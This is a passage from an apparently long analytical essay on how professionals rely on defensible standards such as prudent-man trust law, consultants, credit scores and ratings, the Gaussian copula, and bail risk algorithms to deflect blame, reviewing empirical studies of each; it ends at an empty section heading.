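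Del Guercio (1996), in *The distorting effect of the prudent-man laws on institutional equity investments*, compared investment managers with different exposure to this liability. Bank managers tilted their portfolios significantly towards shares that courts regarded as prudent, while mutual fund managers did not. Banks might simply have attracted more cautious clients, but a later change in the law helps to rule out that explanation, because it changed what trustees could defend while leaving their clients and the companies largely unchanged.

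Between the mid-1980s and 2006, one state after another told courts to judge a trust's portfolio as a whole. *Constrained by law* (Cassella, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) found that trusts had favoured prudent shares before the reform and moved out of them afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *Inelastic Equity Markets* (2024), found that before the reform, prudent shares made up almost 12 percentage points more of a trust's portfolio than of the portfolios of other institutions in the same state. Afterwards the difference was 3 points. *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2007) found that trustees also moved somewhat towards shares in general, by about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

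After the law changed, the trusts' average returns rose by around two percentage points a year while volatility fell, according to a summary of the research by Rizzo, in *When “playing it safe” backfires in financial markets*. The old rule had therefore made trustees choose portfolios that were both riskier and less profitable. Some of the improvement may have come from the new law's positive duty to diversify, and not only from trustees no longer having to defend every share.

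This is stronger evidence than anything on pension consultants or fairness opinions that professionals will choose what they can defend over what is better for the people they serve. It supports the prediction about scrutiny, since managers exposed to lawsuits behaved differently from those who were not. It also comes close to showing that an official label can change choices without adding information, because trustees changed their holdings even though the reform gave them no new information about Merck or any other company. The inferior practice lasted for decades after economists had explained the benefits of diversification in the 1950s, but trustees were bound by a legal standard and were not free to drop it. A trustee who followed that standard against their own judgment was doing something more respectable than looking for an excuse.

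### Management consultants and decisions already made

The usual criticism of management consultants is that executives hire them to approve decisions the executives have already made. Suppose a chief executive wants to close a factory and hires a well-known firm, which studies the company and recommends the closure. The workers then have to argue against an outside analysis instead of one person's preference, the board can say that it took advice, and if the closure goes wrong, some of the blame falls on the consultants.

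Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, surveyed 70 academics who study management and productivity, and 37 current or former consultants. Sixty-four per cent of the academics and 52 per cent of the consultants agreed that consultants usually "mainly help implement tough decisions" that management wanted to take anyway, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy. These are opinions from two small groups, though the consultants' agreement carries some weight because the statement is rather unflattering to them. The statement also does not cover errors. An executive may want legitimacy to get a plan past the staff, which is different from wanting less blame if the plan fails.

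Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023 to study what happens to consultancies' clients. Companies in Belgium must report their sales to each business customer, so the records show which companies paid any of ten major strategy consultancies, and how much. The researchers looked for years in which a company's spending on these firms jumped to at least three times its recent average and rose by at least €50,000. They then compared each of these clients with a weighted group of companies from the same industry that had no such jump.

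Over the next five years, clients produced on average 3.6 per cent more value per worker than the comparison group, and their average wages were 2.7 per cent higher. Dismissals rose slightly, but there was no measurable increase in plant closures, and workers' share of company income did not fall. Profitability, if anything, dipped briefly. Companies that started out less productive gained more. A broader measure of productivity that includes capital showed no average gain. Consultants were not assigned to companies at random, so part of the effect may reflect companies that were about to improve anyway.

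These results count against the view that consultants are mainly an alibi for cutting jobs and wages, but they do not refute the argument about legitimacy. If managers knew that a department needed reorganizing but feared the reaction, a report that allowed them to act would raise productivity even if it contained nothing new. The consultants' cover would then have led to a better decision than the defensive one, which was to leave the department alone.

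Experiments give the best support for the view that clients buy expertise. Bijnens and colleagues cite trials in India and Mexico in which researchers offered consulting to randomly chosen companies, whose performance improved substantially. The managers had not picked the consultants to endorse their own plans, so the advice itself must have helped. However, basic practices such as quality control often have more room for improvement at companies in developing countries than at a large Belgian firm.

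Consultants can also offer a comparison that no employee could make. A logistics director may know everything about the company's own warehouses but not know whether their costs are high, because competitors do not share their figures. A consultant who has worked in twenty other warehouses does know. This knowledge would be worth paying for even if the client's managers were cleverer than the consultants. It could also explain the larger gains among less productive companies, which have the most to learn from a comparison. But those companies also have the most to gain from a reorganization that their managers had been afraid to start, so the larger gains fit both explanations.

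Consultants may also settle arguments. If two divisions want the same investment budget, each will produce a forecast in its own favour, and nobody inside the company is neutral. An outsider's report can end the dispute and let work begin. One respondent to the survey said that consultants help with problems "too political to solve internally". Another said that staff often know the recommendations already, and that consultants contribute by presenting them coherently to the decision-makers.

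This makes one of the predictions less useful as a test, because a report that settles an argument changes the company's choice without adding information, just as a report bought for cover would. But a report can settle a quarrel between two divisions even if the board and the shareholders never hear of it, while it can protect the chief executive from their blame only if they know it exists. The Belgian tax records can't be used to tell these two purposes apart because they show what companies paid, not who read the reports.

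For management consultants, only the prediction that advice changes choices without informing them has support, and that support comes from testimony that fits dispute settlement equally well. The study did not test whether companies under closer scrutiny hire more consultants. It also does not show that clients continued to rely on useless advice, since their productivity rose on average. More than 70 per cent of the engagements ended within a year, which is consistent with companies hiring consultants for a particular decision, whether they want knowledge or protection. A notable share of engagements had no formal measure of success, so some clients may never have learned whether the advice was good.

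## Credit scores, credit ratings and standard financial models

A credit score or a standard financial model applies one formula to every case, so a decision-maker who uses it can claim to have had no influence on the answer. When a board hires a consultant, by contrast, critics can ask who chose the firm and who paid it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt fixed quantitative rules largely so that they can claim this neutrality. In his account, experts can rely on their own judgment only if the public trusts them. Otherwise they have to show a calculation that anyone could repeat, so they adopt the rules whether or not the rules give better answers.

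### Engineers who had to show their sums

Porter's best-known American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to the book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A 1936 law allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs. The law changed little at first, Porter (1996) recounts in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the arithmetic closely.

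The pressure came from companies that the projects hurt. Electric utilities objected to public dams that generated power, and railroads objected to canals. At the hearings, their representatives made the Corps explain how it had forecast freight traffic and which interest rate it had assumed. The utilities complained that its estimates ignored how electricity use varies over the day. The companies won few of these disputes, but the engineers could no longer defend a figure by appealing to their own discretion.

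The Corps had more serious trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the West. Both agencies wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Local people would have to pay part of the cost of a Bureau project, as an interviewee explains in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*. A presidential directive gave the job to whichever agency's purpose, irrigation or flood control, brought the larger benefits. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than ten years. Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such fight, and the government increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

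None of this required evidence that the uniform methods picked better dams. In a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, a man who had worked for both agencies doubted that later refinements had improved the answers, but said "at least it looks better". Still, a rule adopted to protect decision-makers can also make decisions fairer. In Porter and Florin's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter warned against idealizing a welfare system in which a few officials decide by their own sense of need, because the officials may favour people close to them.

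Professions with more standing resisted uniform rules. According to Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024), experienced British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in the nineteenth century that no formula could establish whether an insurance company was sound, and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". Leading American accountants made a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s but largely lost, because regulators and courts did not trust them to interpret the figures. Doctors continued to use their own judgment to diagnose patients, although regulators imposed quantitative tests on new drugs.

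If Porter is right, the decision-makers who turn to numbers first will be those with the most hostile audience, whether or not their numbers are the best. The Corps is not a clean test of this because its budget for water projects grew enormously in the same years, which would have justified closer accounting even in an agency everybody trusted.

### How 620 became a dividing line

Credit scores began with better evidence. The FICO score, the most widely used in America, ranks people by their chance of having credit trouble in the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. The Fair Isaac Corporation calculates it from a person's borrowing history, without using income or assets. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk. Mortgages last far longer than two years, and researchers at Freddie Mac found that the score lost about a quarter of its predictive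 power over a window of three to five years.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders, telling them to apply three levels of scrutiny based on credit scores. Applicants who scored above 660 needed a basic review, and those between 620 and 660 needed a comprehensive one. For applicants below 620, lenders were to examine the whole credit history especially closely and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Fannie Mae set similar thresholds. Its research had found that borrowers who scored 620 or below were a very small group but accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

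Neither company made 620 a minimum at the time, and nothing in the research suggested that a borrower at 619 differed from one at 620. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain how lenders came to treat 620 as a cutoff. Lenders had contracted to follow the guidance and could lose the companies' business if they ignored it. The two companies also built the cutoff into underwriting software, which most lenders came to use. If the software returned "approve", the lender usually made the loan without further work. If it returned "refer", an employee had to collect more documents, perhaps interview the applicant, and reach a judgment. Approving a borrower at 619 therefore left an employee with a decision to defend, whereas approving one at 620 required no explanation.

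*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) measured the consequences in more than a million home loans that lenders had sold to investors between 2001 and 2006. Among loans for which borrowers supplied little or no proof of income, about twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was higher by 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points, against an average of 5 per cent. Interest rates and down payments did not differ between the two groups. Where borrowers had fully documented their income, Keys and colleagues found a similar jump in the number of loans at 600 but no difference in defaults, as one would expect if the extra defaults at 620 came from lenders neglecting what the score leaves out.

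Keys and colleagues blamed securitization, the pooling and resale of loans. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with scores above 620, so lenders expected to sell those loans and screened them less carefully. Bubb and Kaufman replied that lenders were following the two companies' instructions on how closely to screen loans, and that the same pattern would appear even if every lender kept its loans.

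To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose investigating an applicant costs 1 per cent of the loan and identifies one in five future defaulters. Investigation then pays only if the applicant's chance of default is above 5 per cent. Suppose applicants with a score of 620 have exactly that risk. Just below that score, 5.1 per cent of applicants would default, but lenders investigate and turn away a fifth of the future defaulters, which leaves a default rate of about 4.1 per cent. Just above it, lenders don't investigate, and 4.9 per cent default. The group that was safer before investigation therefore defaults more often, even though every lender has acted sensibly.

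The two explanations differ over whether lenders sold a larger share of loans just above the line. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether they did. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also covered loans lenders had kept, and found jumps in lending and defaults at both 620 and 660 but no jump in the share sold. The jumps persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying. Keys and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed two separate markets, loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and loans for private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18 per cent of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, presented further evidence that securitization affected screening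 of poorly documented loans, partly through how quickly lenders could sell them. Resale may well have weakened screening, but the jump at 620 is poor evidence for it.

On either account, lenders examined borrowers less closely where the credit score allowed it. Neither study measured whether loan officers feared blame, and saving the cost of an investigation would be reason enough to skip it. The decline in scrutiny also made default predictions less accurate. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates by recorded data such as scores. A default model fitted to earlier loans then predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers with low scores and little documentation. The model had depended, without anyone intending it, on loan officers noticing things that were not in the data.

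### A lender that bore its own losses

Scoring can also work as its advocates hope. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. More than a third of its borrowers defaulted within a year. Until June 2001, staff at each dealership interviewed applicants, nobody looked at credit histories, and every buyer put down at least $600. The company then began to score each applicant. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and offered safer ones larger loans for better cars.

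Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. Among risky applicants the gain came mostly from better repayment, since the higher down payment deterred people who would have defaulted, while among safe applicants it came from lending more. The study compares one year with another without a control group, and applications fell by 12 per cent between the two. But the applicants' characteristics barely changed, and profit improved at every dealership. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, adds that profits became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the score partly replaced the varying skill of local staff.

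The company spent several years developing its own score, although buying a standard one that everyone in the business recognized would have been cheaper and easier to defend. It apparently did so because standard scores did a poor job of telling apart people who all had bad records. The company collected the payments itself and lost money when they stopped. Such a firm has reason to pay for a more accurate score even if no outsider will recognize it, whereas a lender that plans to sell its loans needs a score that the buyer already accepts.

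### Ratings as permission to buy

A credit rating is an agency's judgment, on a scale of letters, of how likely a bond is to default. AAA is the best grade, and everything down to BBB counts as investment grade. Rules later began to refer to these ratings. In 1975, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognized agencies rated highly. By the 2000s, regulations or their own organizations' mandates stopped many investment managers from buying anything below investment grade, or strictly limited how much they could hold (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*). The rating was a safe harbour, a condition that protects whoever meets it. Managers kept to the rules by buying AAA bonds, but not by buying unrated bonds that they had carefully researched for months.

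Banks could create highly rated bonds by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool in slices, called tranches. The resulting security was called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if very many borrowers default. The top tranche's safety therefore depends on whether borrowers tend to default together, and the standard tool for estimating that was a family of models called the Gaussian copula.

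The simplest version adds two random numbers for each borrower, both drawn from bell-shaped distributions. One is the same for all borrowers and can stand for the state of the economy, and the other is the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if the total falls below a cut-off chosen to match that borrower's individual risk. The correlation, a figure between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the shared number counts. In a very large pool of equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, the chance that more than a fifth default is about 0.4 per cent if the correlation is 0.1, about 4 per cent if it is 0.3 and about 7.5 per cent if it is 0.6. The expected number of defaults is the same each time, so an investor who looked only at the average risk would miss the difference. *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)*, by Shah and Steinhardt, explains that even with the right correlation, the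 model makes extreme events happen together too rarely.

The rating agencies had little data on how closely mortgage securities moved together. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of mortgage, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies estimated default risks from a period in which house prices had risen almost continuously. Under these assumptions, a bank could combine BBB tranches of risky mortgage pools into a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and get most of it rated AAA. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's software to check a planned deal. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn the rating. A senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs responded with a blank stare when asked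 which correlation model the firm used, because the firm had no model of its own.

When house prices fell, the mortgages defaulted together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs of this kind, the insurer AIG lost $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

Buyers relied on ratings almost entirely, but avoiding blame was only one possible reason. Many managers were obeying a rule, and others presumably believed the ratings. Analysis was also expensive compared with what it could earn. One interviewee asked who would read a whole prospectus and hire a lawyer for a tranche that paid 0.03 percentage points above the benchmark rate. But official reliance on the ratings helped make them wrong. Once a grade determined who could buy a bond, sellers designed bonds to reach that grade, and the sellers' demand for risky mortgage tranches displaced the specialist buyers who used to examine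 the underlying loans.

### Why bankers kept a model they distrusted

The most familiar standard measure of risk inside banks is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. One way to calculate it is to work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 1,000 trading days. If the loss would have been above $10 million on only ten of them, the one-day value-at-risk at the 99 per cent level is $10 million. The figure does not reflect how large the losses on those ten days were, so a portfolio that would have lost $11 million on each has the same value-at-risk as one that would have lost $500 million on each.

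J.P. Morgan published its value-at-risk method in 1994, and two years later the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. A risk manager who stayed within a value-at-risk limit could point to an officially accepted method. But value-at-risk is easier to check than a rating on a ten-year security. If the model is accurate, a bank's losses should exceed the 99 per cent figure on two or three trading days a year, and supervisors demand more capital from banks whose losses exceed it too often.

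The Gaussian copula is more revealing, because many of its users in banks' derivatives departments already thought it was bad. MacKenzie and Spears conducted 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants, the specialists who build banks' models. Five quants gave their opinion of the copula before the financial crisis, and four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. Their main complaint was that the model matched market prices only if they entered different correlations for different tranches of the same pool, although the model treats correlation as a property of the whole pool.

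For some years, banks had no better model. Alternatives appeared in the second half of the 2000s, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a minor participant in the market, that adopted one. Much of the reason was how banks paid their traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 and the bank's model values it at 95. If the accountants accept that valuation, the bank can count the difference of 5 as profit immediately, which raises the trader's bonus that year. If they don't, the bank may spread the profit over ten years, and the trader will probably have left long before the end.

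Accountants had become strict about such profits after the energy company Enron, which had booked them freely, collapsed in 2001, followed by its auditor, Arthur Andersen. They wanted inputs that were observable in the market and deals whose risks the bank had offset. In practice, they treated a correlation as observed if the trader had derived it from market prices with the copula, partly because everyone used that model. Risk controllers used it too. A trader who offset risks according to a better model would have looked reckless to them, and might have lost money for years while the rest of the market kept pricing with the old one.

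A service called Totem reinforced this. Each month it sent banks the same hypothetical CDOs to price and let each compare its answers with the others'. A bank's finance department was happy with prices close to the average, and the easiest way to produce them was to use the usual model with the usual inputs. J.P. Morgan's own quants had devised the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else had. A member of the team had promoted a simpler version as a common language for quoting prices. If everybody agreed on it, he said, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not".

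These bankers come closer to the strong form of the claim than the mortgage lenders or the buyers of AAA bonds, since they kept using a model they believed was inferior when others were available. But most of them wanted a bonus or a workable price, and few seem to have been preparing an excuse. The auditors, who had just watched a competitor disappear and were often not specialists in modelling, were the ones who needed something defensible, and the traders used what the auditors would accept. A decision aid can therefore spread because it offers cover, even among people who don't want cover themselves, if someone who must approve their work wants it.

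Banks kept using the copula model even though, on some days in the crisis, no correlation could make it reproduce market prices. They changed an assumption about how much creditors recover after a default, which made the model work on most days. Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, called the copula the formula that killed Wall Street. MacKenzie and Spears reject that verdict, because the derivatives departments' losses were large but survivable and the ruinous losses came from mortgage securities that agencies had rated.

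### Which features gave cover

Official endorsement protected users from blame most reliably. The Corps had its statute, lenders had Freddie Mac's letter, and bond buyers had rules that named ratings, so each could answer critics by citing an instruction. The copula had less formal backing and depended on common use. Career-concern models describe how common use protects people, since a mistake that everyone makes reveals little about any one of them. A recognized issuer mattered most for ratings, as it does for fairness opinions.

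Recent changes to American mortgage scoring show that official endorsement and a record of past performance do not always go together. From 2008 Fannie Mae set a minimum credit score, with some exceptions. It removed the 620 minimum for loans that go through its software from 16 November 2025, according to its *Announcement SEL-2025-09 Selling Guide Updates* (2025). Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) reports that the software now determines eligibility through its own analysis of risk factors. The head of the housing regulator called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as quoted in Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025). Lenders no longer had the well-known 620 threshold for these loans, but they could still rely on Fannie Mae's approval.

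*FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator let every lender that sells to the two companies use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0. The order was enough to make the new score acceptable for lenders, but investors in the resulting securities were more hesitant. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that in June 2026 market participants were preparing comparisons with the classic FICO score and interim rating policies while they waited for more data. Investors will bear the losses, so they want a record of how the new score performs, and until they have one they convert it into terms of the old score.

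At first, accuracy mattered more for some of these tools than for others. Credit scores had to predict default before lenders would adopt them, and the car company shows that a firm with its own money at risk will keep improving them. Cost-benefit analysis needed only to be uniform enough to survive a hostile hearing. The rating agencies had earned their reputation largely on corporate debt, but buyers also trusted their ratings of mortgage securities, which had hardly any history. The ratings case is the one that should worry an organization considering AI, because a system's good record on one kind of task can make it defensible to use on another where nobody has tested it.

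Once a decision aid is standard, it can apparently survive being wrong, as long as it is wrong for everyone at once. The copula stayed in use after a visible breakdown because so many people's work depended on it. Ratings lost some official support in 2010, when Congress told federal regulators to remove them from their rules, but only after enormous losses and 35 years after the brokers' rule.

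## Judges who follow algorithmic recommendations

A new score or rating usually gives people both information and something to cite if they turn out to be wrong, so it is hard to tell which one changed their behaviour. A 2011 law in Kentucky came close to separating the two. Judges already had an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk, and the state began to recommend what to do about it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to study the effect of a recommendation when the prediction behind it stays the same.

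### The Kentucky bail law

When someone enters jail in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews them and, within 24 hours, phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide on bail. The judge can release the defendant without payment or require money bail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants can't pay a company to put up the money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

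The officer scored each defendant on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer could tell the judge the level but not the total. From 8 June 2011, the new law kept the scoring formula but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

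About 90 per cent of cases fell in the low or moderate groups, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third of all cases. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

Albright's model assumes that judges care about their reputations, and that the public can see a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention. Let p be the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, M the cost to the judge if it happens, d the chance that money bail leads to detention, and D the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail if

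p × M > d × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge bears a penalty of 10 units for a detention and 100 for misconduct after a release. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 5 per cent. If a recommendation to release reduces the penalty for misconduct from 100 to 60, the limit rises to 8.3 per cent. The judge now releases defendants whose risk falls between the two limits, although the judge's opinion of their risk has not changed.

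Albright uses the model to compare the predictions of two theories. If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information about risk, the law should have had no effect, since judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations make a visible mistake less damaging to judges, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

### How judges responded

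Albright studied first bail decisions between 18 March 2011, when the state last revised the checklist, and 30 June 2013, just before it switched to another tool. The paper's text puts the total at about 131,000 cases, but its main results table lists 142,466. Albright excluded the many minor offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change could have affected who came before the judges.

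One comparison used high-risk defendants as a control group, because they received no recommendation before or after the law. Release without money bail rose by about half among low- and moderate-risk defendants, or about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. However, the data cover less than three months before the law, a short period for checking whether the two groups' release rates had been moving in parallel.

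The other comparison was between defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is hardly safer than one with 14, but only the first came with a recommendation to release. After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high", and some from prior felony convictions, which were more common just above the boundary. Both influences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40 per cent, since only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail.

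### Judges who had not been looking at the scores

The law also required officers and judges to consider the risk level, which they could leave out of their conversations before June 2011. This change could confound the experiment. If many judges had been ignoring the levels, the law gave them new information as well as a recommendation, and that information could explain part of the effect. The court data do not record the telephone conversations, so they cannot show how often the risk level was discussed before the law changed.

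Albright estimated how often judges used the risk levels before the law required them to consider them, using release rates at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes at this boundary but the recommendation does not, because neither group had a recommendation before the law and both were recommended for release after it. The gap in release rates therefore measures how judges respond to the label. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

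In the other 20 per cent, the law may have introduced judges to the label, so Albright subtracted a fifth of the label's effect from the estimate of 6.2 points. At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the label's effect is at most 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. A fifth of 8.1 is about 1.6, so the recommendation alone raised the release rate for defendants near the boundary by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

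This correction assumes that judges who had ignored the levels would respond to them as other judges did, and that judges used them equally often at both boundaries. The 80 per cent figure is also rough. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant, and the estimates for the short period before the law are noisy.

A simpler check avoids most of these assumptions. About 7 per cent of cases involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with no points. A judge could tell that such a person was low-risk without hearing the label. Release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in this group, from 66 per cent. The judges seem unlikely to have learned anything about these defendants from the new law.

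### Whether blame explains the change

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame. Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", but did not measure complaints, press coverage or lost elections. A recommendation could also make release more attractive in other ways.

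Albright gives some anecdotes in support. During New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. So people cite rules to deflect blame, and the public punishes departures from an assessment, but the anecdotes don't show how much either possibility influenced Kentucky's judges.

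Judges may also have released more defendants out of respect for the law, regardless of press coverage, because they thought an elected legislature was entitled to decide how many people the state should jail. Private loss aversion could also have produced the pattern, as could convenience, although judges needed only a few words to override the recommendation. In the April 2025 abstract, Albright says the results are consistent with reduced liability. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, which appears to be newer, refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is vaguer but fits the evidence better.

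Such effects may also be short-lived. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an earlier evaluation by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as bureaucratic support for the tool waned. If judges needed only a law to point to, they should have kept using the assessments for as long as the law was in force. Perhaps a recommendation protects judges only while the people above them visibly support it. Or perhaps judges complied with a new policy for a while and then went back to their habits.

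### When the recommendation is to detain

In Kentucky, the state recommended release, the choice that judges could be blamed for. Detention is usually the safer choice for a judge even without a recommendation, which complicates the finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges follow recommendations to detain more often just before an election. A judge who was afraid of looking soft might have detained the same people without an algorithm. It would be more telling if judges also followed recommendations to release more often before an election, because a judge who relied on the algorithm for cover would have reason to do that, while one who simply wanted to look tough would not.

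Misconduct barely changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

Immigration officers are a more extreme example of deference. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release and cut its referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so that it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change and found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

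Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have referred or recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, so disagreeing with the tool carried a concrete risk of being overruled.

Before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges defer so completely to a tool that recommends detention, and suggests that officers do so because they lack judges' independence. Judges don't always favour the harsher option. In one study Hausman cites, they overrode more than half of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

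Hausman's study cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation as the Kentucky study does because, as Albright points out, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Hausman also acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations. An officer who detained more people after June 2017 may have believed they were more likely to flee.

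The episode shows how managers can change policy through software. The rules still required an individual decision about each person, according to *disappearance of discretionary detention*, and officers still formally made one. ICE changed thousands of these decisions by changing what the tool could recommend, without having to order any officer to detain anyone.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

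Even if judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves, their decisions do not necessarily get worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Evaluating their decisions required knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. But cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. By tracking how defendants' misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

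*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct, however poor their judgment. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges could have done better by choosing at random whom to release. For most of these judges, misconduct would have been lower if fear of blame had stopped them from overriding the algorithm.

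The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm were hard to pick out in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also much more likely to require treatment or counselling as a condition of release.

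The less successful judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who were clearly low-risk. The increase in detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

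The researchers interpret that last reaction as a failure to filter out noise. But Albright notes that it also fits a fear of blame, because a shocking case can draw attention to lenient judges and make their next mistake more damaging to them. If so, the same fear leads judges to follow a recommendation to detain before an election and to override a recommendation to release after a scandal. So how closely judges follow an algorithm is a poor measure of how much they worry about blame, unless we also know what the algorithm recommended.

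Another limit of the comparison with the algorithm is that it holds each judge's release rate fixed, whereas the recommendations in Kentucky and at ICE changed how many people went free. A judge who defers to the algorithm may get better at picking whom to release while also adopting a release rate that somebody else chose. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much risk the designers chose to accept, and people who agree entirely about the risks can still disagree about how much to accept.

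### Citing the score afterwards

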